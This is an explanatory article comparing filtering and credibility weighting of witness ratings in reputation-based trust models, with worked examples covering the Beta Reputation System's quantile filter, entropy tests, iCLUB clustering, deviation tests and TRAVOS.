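# Weighting witnesses by credibility versus filtering their ratings in reputation-based trust models

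## What are the two ways of handling other agents' ratings?

A reputation-based trust model uses other agents' reports to estimate how likely a stranger is to keep its side of a bargain. The agents may be programs or people. Buyers in an online marketplace need such an estimate, and so do computers that download from one another in a file-sharing network, because they must commit before they can inspect what they will get. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems*, call the agent that must decide the *truster* and the agent it may rely on the *trustee*. One agent can play both roles. A truster's own past dealings with the trustee are usually its best evidence, but in a large system the two may never have met. The truster then asks *witnesses*, third parties that have dealt with the trustee, each to give a *testimony*, typically a count of good and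 bad dealings.

Some witnesses lie, giving unfairly high ratings (*ballot stuffing*) or unfairly low ones (*bad-mouthing*). A witness might overrate a business partner, for example, or underrate the partner's competitor. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer grew suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

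Honest witnesses can mislead too. A witness may keep poor records, or count a two-day delay as a failure when the truster would not mind it. The trustee may also have treated the witness better than it will treat the truster, perhaps because it values the witness more as a customer, a case that Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) raise in *TRAVOS*. Sellers also change over time, and Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen note in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings* that two ratings from different periods can disagree without either being unfair. Strictly, a rating is unfair only if it misstates what the witness experienced, but a truster that sees only the counts cannot tell from a single testimony which of these things has happened.

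A trust model has two broad defences against unreliable ratings from other agents, called witnesses. *Filtering* removes suspicious ratings and combines the rest at full weight. *Credibility weighting*, which many papers call "discounting", learns a score for how reliable each witness's ratings are, the witness's *credibility*, and weights each rating in proportion to that score. Both defences build on the same statistical basis.

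### The beta estimate

Suppose the trustee keeps its bargains with some fixed but unknown probability B. Before it has any evidence, the truster regards every value of B between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After m good dealings and n bad ones, the relative probability of each value is proportional to B^m × (1 − B)^n. That curve is a *beta distribution* with parameters m + 1 and n + 1, and its mean, which serves as the estimate of B, is

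(m + 1) / (m + n + 2)

Jøsang and Ismail built their Beta Reputation System on this formula. It gives 1/2 with no dealings, and 8/10 with seven good dealings and one bad, which is below the raw success rate of 7/8. The extra terms act as one imaginary good dealing and one imaginary bad one, so a single success gives 2/3 rather than 1. They have less effect as real dealings accumulate.

The mean alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A record of 70 good and 10 bad outcomes has the same raw success rate as one of 7 and 1, but its curve is much narrower. Teacy and colleagues measure this with a *confidence* value, the share of the curve within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, it is about 58% for the short record and about 99% for the long one. In their model, TRAVOS, the truster consults witnesses only when its confidence from its own dealings falls below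 a threshold. Above the threshold, a few more observations would improve the estimate only slightly, and the risk of being misled may outweigh the gain.

### When adding up all the counts is right

The simplest way to use witnesses is to add their counts together and apply the same formula to the totals. If two witnesses have counts m₁, n₁ and m₂, n₂, their dealings contribute the factors B^m₁ × (1 − B)^n₁ and B^m₂ × (1 − B)^n₂. When the truster multiplies these factors, the exponents add, which gives the same curve the truster would get from having all those dealings itself.

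That step works only if B has the same value in both factors and in the truster's future dealings with the trustee. The trustee's success rate must therefore not depend on whom it deals with, a condition Teacy and colleagues call "common behaviour". They also require "truth telling", meaning witnesses report their counts accurately, and note that everyone must agree on what counts as a success. Jøsang and Ismail also require independence, so that nobody counts the same feedback twice.

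If common behaviour does not hold, extra testimonies make the truster more confident without making it more accurate. For example, a seller might satisfy regular customers nine times in ten but newcomers only five times in ten. Ten regulars each truthfully report nine good dealings and one bad. A newcomer that pools these reports estimates its chance of a good dealing at 91/102, or about 0.89, with a narrow curve around that estimate, but its actual chance is 0.5. Reports from a hundred more regulars would narrow the curve further without bringing the estimate closer to 0.5.

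Pooling also gives the most influence to whoever reports the largest counts. This is sensible when the counts are true, since more dealings carry more information, but a liar can invent them. Teacy and colleagues give an example in which the existing evidence has parameters 540 and 280, giving an estimate of about 0.66. Adding a testimony with parameters 200 and 200 lowers the estimate to 0.61. Adding one with parameters 5,000 and 5,000 instead lowers it to 0.51, although each testimony alone gives an estimate of exactly 0.5.

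Suppose 20 witnesses have each had eight dealings with a seller that delivered every time. Honest witnesses report all eight dealings as good, while liars report them all as bad. If all 20 witnesses are honest, pooling their reports gives an estimate of 161/162, or about 0.99. With six liars, the totals are 112 good and 48 bad, and the estimate drops to 113/162, or about 0.70. With ten, it is exactly 0.5, the value the truster would have assumed without asking anybody. With 14, it is about 0.30, which is less accurate than that starting value.

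### The two formulas

In *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues write the two defences as small changes to the pooled estimate. Let mᵢ and nᵢ be the numbers of good and bad dealings that witness i reports, and let cᵢ be that witness's credibility, between 0 and 1.

- **Filtering:** (Σmᵢ + 1) / (Σmᵢ + Σnᵢ + 2), where the sums run over the witnesses that survive the filter.
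- **Credibility weighting:** (Σcᵢmᵢ + 1) / (Σcᵢmᵢ + Σcᵢnᵢ + 2), where the sums run over all the witnesses.

In the example with 14 honest witnesses and six liars, a filter that removes exactly the liars leaves 112 good dealings and no bad ones, and the estimate rises back to 113/114, or 0.99. If the truster has instead learned a credibility of 0.9 for each honest witness and 0.1 for each liar, the weighted totals are 100.8 good and 4.8 bad. The liars then lower the estimate only slightly, to 0.95.

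If the truster knows nothing about the witnesses and gives each a credibility of 0.5, the totals shrink to 56 good and 24 bad, and the estimate is 57/82, or about 0.70, as with plain pooling. The curve is wider, so the truster is less confident in this wrong estimate. Weighting corrects the estimate only once honest and dishonest witnesses have different credibility scores, and the truster needs information to tell them apart. A filter can work from the start if the testimonies already collected are enough to show which ones are false.

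Multiplying the counts by cᵢ is the simplest form of weighting, and it has a weakness. If one of the six liars claims 800 bad dealings instead of eight, a credibility of 0.1 still lets 80 of them through, and the estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.54. Jøsang and Ismail had already proposed a different rule, which they took from belief theory, a relative of probability theory that sets aside an explicit share for "don't know". Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen use it in the following form. A witness's good count becomes

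2cᵢmᵢ / ((1 − cᵢ)(mᵢ + nᵢ) + 2)

and its bad count changes in the same way, with nᵢ in place of mᵢ in the numerator. At a credibility of 1 the counts pass through untouched, and at 0 they vanish. In between there is a ceiling: however many dealings a witness claims, its total can never exceed 2cᵢ/(1 − cᵢ). For a credibility of 0.1 that is about 0.22 of one dealing. Under this rule the liar with 800 invented failures barely moves the estimate, which stays at 0.97.

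Jøsang and Ismail base the weight cᵢ on the witness's reputation, on the intuition that feedback from highly reputed agents deserves more attention. But a shop can ship every parcel on time and still lie about its competitors. *Evaluating the trustworthiness of advice about seller agents in e-marketplaces* (Zhang and Cohen, 2008) describes a system for mobile networks, by Buchegger and Le Boudec, in which each node keeps two separate scores for every other node it cares about, one for how correctly that node takes part in the network and one for how likely it is to give true advice. Only the second score measures credibility in the sense relevant here.

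### Three choices behind the labels

Filtering is the special case of weighting in which every credibility weight cᵢ is either 0 or 1. Besides choosing a formula, a designer has to decide how to recognise doubtful testimony and whether to remember who gave it. The terms "weighting" and "filtering" tend to cover these decisions as well as the formula.

A truster can check a testimony against other witnesses' reports or against its own experience, either of the same trustee or of other trustees the witness has rated. Checking against other witnesses requires no past experience of the truster's own, but it generally depends on most of them being honest. Yu and colleagues list a reliable majority of witnesses among the field's simplifying assumptions, which some models adopt and others drop.

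The truster separately decides whether to judge each set of testimonies afresh or keep a record of each witness that carries over from one trustee to the next. It can also either discard a doubtful testimony or give it less weight. In principle, either treatment can be combined with any standard for judging testimonies. For example, a truster could compare testimonies only with one another, keep no record, and still give outliers less weight instead of discarding them.

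Existing models mix the choices. Besides the Beta Reputation System and TRAVOS, Zhang and colleagues examine iCLUB, which clusters similar ratings, and Zhang and Cohen's "personalized" model, which combines a truster's private view of a witness with a public one. Zhang and Cohen also discuss GM–GC, Chen and Singh's method for computing the reputations of raters.

| Model | Yardstick | Record of the witness | Treatment of a doubtful testimony |
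|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Reputation System with a quantile filter | Other testimonies about the same trustee | None | Removal |
| iCLUB | The truster's own ratings; the majority as a last resort | Past ratings, but no credibility score | Removal |
| TRAVOS | Outcomes the truster saw after earlier testimonies | Yes | Shrinking |
| Personalized | The truster's own ratings and the majority's | Yes | Shrinking |
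| GM–GC | Other ratings in the system | Yes | Shrinking |

Most people who contrast filtering with weighting have in mind the pure cases in the top row and the TRAVOS row. iCLUB removes testimonies, as a filter does, but relies first on the truster's own experience. GM–GC weights witnesses by a lasting score, but derives that score from public ratings. The literature also uses the terms inconsistently. Yu and colleagues class ReGreT as a "testimony filtering" approach, although it weights each testimony by a credibility inferred from social relationships. Teacy and colleagues present their own weighting scheme under the heading of filtering.

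Methods are also called *endogenous* or *exogenous*, mostly according to what they use to judge ratings. Teacy and colleagues define an endogenous method as one that uses only the statistical properties of the reported opinions, and an exogenous method as one that uses other information, such as the witness's reputation or its relationship with the trustee. By this definition, the quantile filter is endogenous and TRAVOS is exogenous. The personalized model is both, which Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen acknowledge by listing it twice in their own classification.

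Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015), in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, use a broader definition. They call a method endogenous if it rejects testimonies for deviating from other testimonies or from the truster's first-hand experience, and they count TRAVOS among the endogenous models. The narrower definition seems to fit TRAVOS better, because TRAVOS scores a witness by comparing its earlier testimonies with what the truster later observed, and does not give a testimony less weight merely because it is surprising. The difference matters when reading arguments against endogenous methods, since an objection to methods under one definition need not apply to methods under the other.

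Zhang and Cohen sort the models in two more ways. A *private* method judges a witness by the truster's own experience, and a *public* one by everybody's ratings. A *local* method looks only at ratings of the trustee in question, and a *global* one at ratings of all the trustees the witness has rated. They found no model that was both private and local, which didn't surprise them, because a truster asks for advice when it lacks the experience with the trustee that it would need to check the advisers. This argument is good for a truster with no dealings with the trustee but weaker for one with a few. iCLUB, a later model, is both private and local in the second case. It compares witnesses' ratings of the seller with the truster's own, and switches to ratings of other sellers when the truster has had too few dealings with this one. In the 20-witness example, a truster that has had three good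 dealings with the seller can estimate B at only 0.8, with a wide curve, but it already has a reason to doubt anyone who reports eight failures out of eight.

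## How does filtering work when no record of the witnesses is kept?

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska (2004) added the best-known filter of this kind to the Beta Reputation System in *Filtering Out Unfair Ratings in Bayesian Reputation Systems*. The filter needs only the counts that witnesses report about one trustee. It checks whether each witness's own dealings are compatible with the estimate from all the ratings combined. For example, eight failures in eight dealings would be very surprising from a seller that succeeds 70% of the time.

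### The quantile filter

A witness's counts define a beta curve, just as the truster's own dealings would. A *quantile* of that curve is the point with a given share of the area to its left, so the 1% and 99% quantiles cut off a thin tail on each side. The filter works as follows:

1. Pool the ratings of all the remaining witnesses and compute the pooled estimate.
2. For each witness, find the 1% and 99% quantiles of the beta curve of that witness's own ratings.
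3. Remove every witness for whom the pooled estimate lies outside these two limits.
4. If step 3 removed anyone, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The 20 witnesses have each had eight dealings with a seller that always delivers. An honest witness reports eight good dealings and none bad, so the area under its curve to the left of x is x^9. The lower limit is where this area equals 0.01, which is 0.01^(1/9), or 0.60. The upper limit is where it equals 0.99, which is 0.99^(1/9), or 0.999. A liar reports eight bad dealings, so its limits are 1 minus these values, or 0.001 and 0.40.

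With six liars, the pooled estimate of 0.70 is within the honest witnesses' limits but far above the liars' upper limit, so the filter removes the liars. The estimate then rises to 0.99, which is within the limits of all the remaining witnesses, so the process stops. The results are very different with other numbers of liars.

| Liars among the 20 | First pooled estimate | Witnesses removed | Final estimate |
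|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | The liars | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.599 | Everyone | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | Everyone | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.30 | The honest witnesses | 0.01 |

If the filter removes every witness, the truster falls back on the value it would have assumed without asking any of them. With 14 liars, the filter produces a worse estimate than plain pooling, which would have given 0.30.

In the row with eight liars, the filter removes all 20 witnesses, including the 12 honest ones, because the pooled estimate falls just below the honest witnesses' lower limit of 0.5995. A bare majority of honest witnesses is therefore not enough. In this example the filter succeeds with up to seven liars, or 35%, which fits the finding of Whitby and colleagues that it works best with fewer than about 30% unfair raters.

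More evidence from each witness makes the problem worse. Suppose each of the 20 has had 80 dealings instead of eight. An honest witness's curve is now so narrow that its lower limit is 0.945. Two liars are enough to pull the pooled estimate down to 0.90, and the filter removes all 20 witnesses. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen saw a similar effect in a simulated marketplace where half of the buyers were dishonest. Over 120 days, the share of dishonest buyers that passed the filter fell towards zero, but the share of honest buyers that it rejected rose towards 100%. This happens because each additional good dealing raises an honest witness's lower limit. At a pooled estimate of 0.5, a witness with five good dealings and none bad still passes, since its lower limit is 0.46. A sixth good dealing raises the limit to 0.52, and the filter rejects the witness.

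Part of the problem is that the filter removes all the incompatible witnesses at once. A filter that removed only the most incompatible witness in each round would need more rounds of computation, but it would handle the case with eight liars. It would remove a liar first, since 0.599 lies further into the tail of a liar's curve than of an honest witness's curve. The estimate would then rise to 0.63, back inside the honest witnesses' limits, and the filter would go on to remove the remaining liars.

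Published descriptions of the test differ on where the limits go. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen put them around each witness's own curve, as in the steps above, and so does the pseudocode in the documentation of Openfabric, a software platform. Weng, Miao and Goh, in *Protecting Online Rating Systems from Unfair Ratings*, put them around the majority opinion and remove the testimonies that fall outside. That version could hardly work in the example. With six liars, the pooled curve rests on 160 dealings, so its limits are narrow, at about 0.61 and 0.78, and an honest witness's estimate of 0.9 and a liar's 0.1 both fall outside them.

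The limits themselves are also uncertain. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen give the lower one as 0.1 in their text, but their figure shows 0.01. The 0.1 may be a misprint. If they did run their experiments with 0.1, they tested a much harsher filter. With that value, an honest witness's lower limit in the example would be 0.77, and six liars would be enough to make the filter remove everyone.

### Why honest ratings must be in the majority

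Suppose 14 witnesses report eight successes each and six report eight failures each. The seller may be excellent, with six witnesses bad-mouthing it, or it may be hopeless, with 14 witnesses ballot stuffing. The testimonies are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on them must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. The truster needs a further assumption to choose between the two, and the quantile filter relies on the assumption that the larger body of ratings is honest.

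The result depends on the number of ratings, which may not match the number of witnesses. In the example with 14 honest witnesses and six liars, if one liar claims 800 failures instead of eight, the first pooled estimate drops to 113/954, or 0.12. The filter removes that liar, whose own upper limit is below 0.01. But it also removes all 14 honest witnesses in the same round, because 0.12 is far below their lower limit. The other five liars stay because 0.12 is within their limits. The final estimate is 1/42, or 0.02, even though the seller has never failed and 70% of the witnesses told the truth. A system can guard against this by limiting how many ratings it counts from each witness in a given period, as Zhang and Cohen's personalized model does.

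When honest ratings have a comfortable majority, the filter works from the first day of a market, before anyone has a record, and even for a truster that has never bought anything. The calculation is the same for every truster, so a central server can run it once for each seller and give everyone the result. In the simulation by Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, with 30% of buyers dishonest, the filter identified the dishonest buyers much better than TRAVOS did for the first ten days, while TRAVOS was still gathering experience.

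The filter also treats each seller's ratings separately. If a witness lies about one competitor but tells the truth about everyone else, the filter discards only the false ratings. A single credibility score would either let the false ratings count or reduce the weight of the honest ones too.

When sellers change over time, the system must also discount old ratings. It can multiply each rating by λ^t, where t is the rating's age and λ is a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9, a rating ten periods old counts about a third as much as a new one. Honest witnesses who dealt with the seller at different times may still disagree, but the oldest ratings no longer dominate the pool.

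### The honest witnesses it removes

The filter also removes some honest witnesses when there are no liars. Suppose a seller succeeds nine times in ten and many honest witnesses have had eight dealings each. About 4% of them will have seen five successes or fewer, and for these witnesses an estimate of 0.9 lies above the upper limit. Even witnesses who saw eight successes stay within the limits, so the filter discards only those who saw unusually few. This raises the estimate from 0.90 to about 0.91, an error that hardly matters.

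Large pools cause a more serious problem. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen consider a seller with 500 good ratings and no bad ones, for which the pooled estimate is 501/502, or 0.99801. A witness with k good ratings and no bad ones has an upper limit of 0.99^(1/(k+1)). For k = 3 this is 0.99749, so the filter removes the witness, although it agrees with everybody else. They treat a witness with four good ratings as just inside the limits, but its upper limit is 0.99^(1/5), or 0.99799, which is slightly below the pooled estimate, so the filter removes this witness too. The filter keeps a witness only if it has at least five good ratings, for which the limit is 0.99833.

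If the pool holds N good ratings and no bad ones, the pooled estimate falls short of 1 by 1/(N + 2). The upper limit for a witness with k good ratings and no bad ones falls short of 1 by about 0.01/(k + 1). The filter therefore removes the witness once N exceeds roughly 100 × (k + 1). This happens because the model starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely. Five hundred ratings almost erase the effect of that assumption on the pooled estimate, but four are too few to erase it from the witness's own curve.

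Taken literally, the steps can remove every witness even when all of them agree. If 112 honest witnesses each report eight good dealings out of eight, the pooled estimate is 897/898, which is just above each witness's upper limit. The filter therefore removes them all and leaves the truster with an estimate of 0.5, despite 896 good dealings reported and no bad ones. The four steps include no rule against emptying the pool, though an implementer would presumably add one.

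Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen found the milder form of this problem in their simulation. With 20% of buyers dishonest, the filter began to reject honest buyers after 20 to 40 days, and it rejected more of them when buyers gave more ratings. So in a busy market the filter can gradually become less accurate even if the share of dishonest buyers stays the same. Wider limits would reduce the effect, as would a comparison that accounted for the uncertainty in both curves.

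### Filters that look for another pattern

Dellarocas (2000), in *Immunizing Online Reputation Reporting Systems Against Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior*, assumed that unfair ratings are too high, instead of making an assumption about their number. According to *An Integrated Clustering-Based Approach to Filtering Unfair Multi-Nominal Testimonies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2012), the method uses an algorithm to split the ratings into a lower and a higher group, then discards the higher group as ballot stuffing.

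Splitting the ratings into a higher and a lower group and discarding the higher one can work even when most witnesses lie. If a seller always fails and 14 of 20 witnesses praise it, this leaves the six honest reports and an estimate of 0.02. But the method fails against bad-mouthing, where witnesses give unfairly low ratings. If six liars do this to a seller that always delivers, the method discards the 14 honest reports and the estimate is again 0.02. Even if nobody lies, it discards the higher honest ratings and makes the seller look worse than it is. The method therefore suits settings where something else already prevents unfairly low ratings.

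Weng and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on the beta distribution, and based theirs on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If p is the share of good dealings, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy H is 1 when good and bad are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. The "quality" of a testimony is, in effect, 1 − H, so a one-sided record has high quality and an evenly mixed one has low quality. The truster starts with its own ratings and considers the testimonies one by one. If a testimony's quality is within a set threshold of the quality of the ratings combined so far, the truster adds it to them and recalculates their quality. Otherwise it discards the testimony. Weng and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45 generally worked best. Smaller thresholds discarded too many honest testimonies, and thresholds of about 0.7 or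 more discarded none at all.

In their simulation, 100 buyers rated one seller, whose chance of giving good service started at 0.9 and drifted over 1,000 transactions. Dishonest buyers lied 70% of the time. Under bad-mouthing, the test cut the mean squared error of the estimates by 79%, bringing the typical error down from about 0.15 to 0.07. When the liars reported the opposite of what they had experienced, it cut the error by 72%. Under ballot stuffing, it cut the error by only 0.4%, because praising a seller that is already good does little harm.

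The test makes a single pass, so it screened 100 testimonies in 0.02 seconds, compared with 1.46 seconds for Weng and colleagues' implementation of the quantile filter. It was more accurate than the quantile filter under ballot stuffing and opposite reporting, but less accurate under bad-mouthing.

The test is weak against bad-mouthing because its formula uses entropy, which is the same for p and 1 − p. As Weng and colleagues point out, a witness that reports eight good dealings out of ten has the same quality as one that reports eight bad dealings out of ten. In the 20-witness example, every testimony has a quality of 0.53, so the test cannot separate honest testimonies from false ones.

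A truster with no dealings of its own starts with an estimate of 0.5, which has a quality of zero. All 20 testimonies differ from that quality by 0.53, which is more than the recommended threshold, so the truster would discard them all if it followed the published steps exactly. The order of the testimonies also matters, because each one the truster accepts changes the standard for the next. The test detects differences in how mixed the records are. This is useful when lies make a record more or less mixed than it should be, but the test misses a complete reversal of the ratings because the mixture stays the same.

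### Using the truster's own experience as the standard

A truster can't tell from testimonies alone which witnesses to believe, but if it has dealt with the seller, it can compare their ratings with its own. It doesn't need to keep a score for any witness. iCLUB, the method of Liu and colleagues, finds the group of witnesses whose ratings resemble the truster's and ignores the other ratings.

The method accepts ratings on several levels, such as one to five stars. It turns each witness's counts into shares, so a record of 0, 1, 4, 2 and 1 ratings on the five levels becomes 0, 0.125, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each record is then a point in five-dimensional space. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN starts at one point, adds every point within a fixed radius, then every point within that radius of the new ones, and so on until it can reach no more. It repeats this from an unvisited point until every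 point belongs to a cluster. The truster trusts the witnesses in its own cluster.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with ten witnesses, eight of them dishonest, and a radius of 0.3. The truster has given the seller mostly one star. The two honest witnesses lie within 0.1 of the truster's point, and the eight liars, who report mostly four and five stars, form a separate cluster. Two of these liars, one with only five-star ratings and one with a mixture of three, four and five stars, are 0.62 apart. They are in the same cluster because other liars form a chain between them with no gap larger than 0.3. The truster keeps the two honest witnesses, although the liars outnumber them four to one.

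If the radius is too small, the cluster excludes honest witnesses whose experience differed slightly from the truster's, and if it is too large, a chain can connect honest witnesses to liars. In simulations with one seller and 10 or 100 witnesses, radii between 0.3 and 0.5 generally worked. No radius reliably caught liars who shifted their ratings by a single level. Liu and colleagues suggest treating such small shifts as differences of taste, which is reasonable enough because the method does not try to distinguish liars from honest witnesses who have different standards.

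This local comparison needs a fair number of dealings. Suppose the truster has had three, one of them bad by chance, with a seller that other honest witnesses have found faultless. On a two-level scale its point is 0.47 away from theirs, outside the radius, so it would have no neighbours and would reject every witness. In the simulations, accuracy levelled off after about 12 dealings when witnesses dealt with the seller as often as the truster did. By then the truster needs advice much less, since ten good dealings out of ten already give it an estimate of 0.92 without witnesses.

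When the truster has had too few dealings with a new seller, iCLUB runs the local comparison for every other seller the truster knows well and lists the witnesses who passed every time. It then clusters the ratings of the new seller and keeps the cluster with the most witnesses from this list.

In another example from Liu and colleagues, three of ten witnesses, W8, W9 and W10, were honest about all four sellers that the truster knew. The ratings of a fifth seller form two clusters, one from W5 and W8 and the other from the remaining eight witnesses. The truster keeps the larger cluster because it includes W9 and W10, two of the three honest witnesses. It therefore rejects W8, which lied this time despite its perfect record, and accepts W1, which was honest about this seller but had lied about three of the others. A lasting credibility score would have led the truster to believe W8 and reject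 W1.

A complete newcomer has no list. iCLUB then keeps the largest cluster, and the need for an honest majority returns.

Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003), in *Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, use a simpler comparison, the *deviation test*. Their agents are wireless devices, or nodes, that forward one another's messages and try to detect nodes that don't. A node accepts a report only if it differs from the node's own current rating by at most a threshold, which they set at 0.5. The node averages the accepted reports and adds the average to its own counts, so a hundred witnesses add no more evidence than one. They considered keeping a trust score for each witness but decided against it, because judging each report on its own was simpler and, they thought, made trust management unnecessary.

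In the 20-witness example, the truster has an estimate of 0.8 from three good dealings. It accepts the honest reports, which give 0.9, and rejects the false ones, which give 0.1, regardless of how many witnesses lie.

A truster with no dealings of its own starts with an estimate of 0.5, and both kinds of report are within the threshold. If six of the 20 witnesses lie and the truster averages all 20 reports, it gets 5.6 good dealings and 2.4 bad ones, and its estimate becomes 0.66. From then on it rejects the liars. With 14 liars, its estimate becomes 0.34 and it rejects the honest witnesses instead. The first batch of reports can therefore determine which witnesses the truster accepts later, until its own observations correct the mistake. Weng and colleagues object more generally that a single node's experience may not be representative, and Muller and colleagues make the related objection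 that such tests reject the reports that could change the truster's mind.

Buchegger and Le Boudec simulated networks of 25, 49 and 100 nodes in which each node had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being a liar. Nodes that relied only on their own observations took very long to detect all the misbehaving nodes. Nodes that accepted every report were faster but condemned many innocent nodes. The deviation test prevented most of these false accusations and was still faster than first-hand observation alone, even with many liars, although its advantage shrank as the number of liars grew.

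Only liars who swapped the good and bad counts caused innocent nodes to be condemned. Others altered one count by 20%, a change often small enough to pass the test but too small to do much damage during the simulation. Buchegger and Le Boudec still saw a danger in slow, deliberate distortion and planned to counter it by gradually giving old information less weight.

Mundinger and Le Boudec (2005) later studied the deviation test mathematically in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*. They found that lying affects the ratings only when the share of liars exceeds a critical value.

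A simplified case shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a node forwards 90% of messages and liars claim that it forwards none. The truster's rating drifts towards the average of its own observations and the reports it accepts, with old information fading. While the rating is above 0.5, the truster rejects every lie, and the rating stays near 0.9. If chance failures push the rating below 0.5, the truster begins to accept the lies. If they make up a share s of the information it takes in, its rating drifts towards 0.9 × (1 − s). For s below 4/9, or about 44%, that value is above 0.5, so the rating recovers and the truster rejects the lies again. For a larger s, the rating stays low. If it falls below 0.4, honest witnesses who report 0.9 fail the test, and the truster uses only the lies and its own observations.

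## How does an agent learn a witness's credibility from its own experience?

A truster can compare a witness's past reports with the outcomes of its own later dealings with the sellers. TRAVOS, the model of Teacy and colleagues, turns these comparisons into a score between 0 and 1 and uses the score to weaken the witness's next report. Because witnesses are judged against the truster's own experience, most of them do not have to be honest.

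### Scoring the witness

Suppose a witness reports 45 good and 5 bad dealings with a seller, which gives an estimate of 46/52, or 0.88. The truster would like to know how things turned out when the witness made the same report before, but it has probably never received exactly the same report twice. Teacy and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, or *bins*, and treat all reports whose estimates fall in the same bin as alike. With five equal bins, the truster scores the witness as follows:

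1. Find the bin that contains the report's estimate, here 0.8 to 1.
2. Collect the outcomes of the truster's own dealings, with any seller, that followed a report from this witness in that bin.
3. Form the beta curve for those outcomes.
4. Take the share of the curve's area that lies inside the bin. This is the witness's *probability of accuracy*.

If nine of these outcomes were good and one was bad, the curve has parameters 10 and 2. The area to the left of x is 11x^10 − 10x^11, which is 0.32 at x = 0.8. The accuracy is the remaining area, between 0.8 and 1, which is 0.68. The observed success rate of 0.9 is well inside this bin, but ten outcomes are too few to rule out a true rate below 0.8. If all ten outcomes were good, the accuracy would be 0.91.

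Each bin has its own score, so a witness can score high for accuracy when it praises sellers and low when it criticises them, as a seller's competitor might.

The score measures how useful a witness is to this truster, not how honest it is. If sellers treat regular customers better than newcomers, a newcomer that follows a regular's praise may have only five good dealings out of ten. The regular's accuracy in the top bin is then about 0.01, even though all its reports were true.

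### Shrinking the report

The truster next moves the report towards the uniform curve, which stands for knowing nothing. The uniform curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation, a measure of width, of 0.289. If E and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the report's own curve and ρ is the accuracy, the adjusted values are

E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5)

σ′ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289)

An accuracy of 1 leaves the report unchanged, and an accuracy of 0 turns it into the uniform curve. The truster then finds the beta curve with the adjusted mean and standard deviation. With K = E′(1 − E′)/σ′² − 1, the adjusted counts are E′K − 1 good dealings and (1 − E′)K − 1 bad ones. The truster adds these to its own counts and the adjusted counts from other witnesses, then computes its estimate as usual.

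For the report of 45 good and 5 bad dealings, E is 0.885 and σ is 0.044. An accuracy of 0.68 lowers E to 0.761 and raises σ to 0.123, which makes K about 11.1. The report then counts as 7.4 good dealings and 1.7 bad ones, or about nine in all, compared with 34 if the counts had been multiplied by 0.68.

The gap between the two methods grows with the number of dealings the witness claims. In the table, 90% of the reported dealings are good and the accuracy is 0.68.

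| Dealings reported | Dealings counted by TRAVOS | Dealings left by simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 34 |
| 500 | 14.0 | 339 |
| 5,000 | 16.2 | 3,389 |

The adjustment reduces large counts the most because they make the report's curve very narrow. The standard deviation is 0.044 for 50 dealings and 0.013 for 500. Both are small compared with 0.289, and the adjustment raises them to 0.123 and 0.102. A report can't count as more than about 17 dealings, however many the witness claims, so a liar gains little by inventing thousands.

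This ceiling rises steeply with accuracy. For the same kind of report, it is 1.6 dealings at an accuracy of 0.2, about 500 at 0.95 and about 11,000 at 0.99, so exaggeration by a witness with an almost perfect record can still have a large effect.

Teacy and colleagues also shrink the mean, because otherwise a truster with no other information would adopt an unreliable witness's estimate unchanged. As a side effect, entirely good reports can lower the truster's estimate. Suppose the truster has had three good dealings with a seller, so its estimate is 0.8, and 20 honest witnesses with accuracies of 0.2 each report eight good dealings and none bad. After shrinking, each report counts as 0.70 good and 0.23 bad dealings, and the estimate falls to 0.76. Multiplying the counts by a credibility score would never do this, because zero bad dealings would stay zero.

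### A report from a competitor

*Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (Teacy, 2006) gives an example in which this calculation changes the truster's decision. An agent wants to hire a supplier of web content. It has had three good dealings with one supplier, which gives an estimate of 0.8, but the record is too short for it to be confident, so it asks three witnesses. The first reports 15 good dealings and 46 bad, the second 4 good and 1 bad, and the third 3 good and none bad. Pooling the three reports gives an estimate of 0.32, so the agent would switch to another supplier, which it rates at 0.61.

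The agent doesn't know that the witness with the bad report is a competitor of the supplier. The report gives an estimate of 0.25, in the bin from 0.2 to 0.4. When this witness made such reports in the past, the agent went on to have 11 good outcomes and 4 bad ones. Only 0.0049 of the area under the resulting curve lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so the agent counts the 61 reported dealings as about 0.02 of a dealing. The other two witnesses have accuracies of 0.78 and 0.74. Together the three reports now count as 4.6 good dealings and 0.9 bad ones, the estimate rises to 0.74, and the agent hires the supplier it first preferred.

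TRAVOS discards the competitor's report, although a model that reinterprets reports could make use of its habit of criticising good suppliers.

### Where the bins cause trouble

The third witness in that example also shows how much a report's weight can depend on where a bin ends. Its report of three good dealings gives an estimate of exactly 0.8, and Teacy places it in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, where the witness has a good record. If the witness had reported four good dealings, the estimate would have been 0.83, which falls in the top bin, where its record of five good outcomes and three bad gives an accuracy of only 0.09. The report would then have counted as 0.2 of a good dealing instead of 2.1, although it would have been more favourable and based on more evidence.

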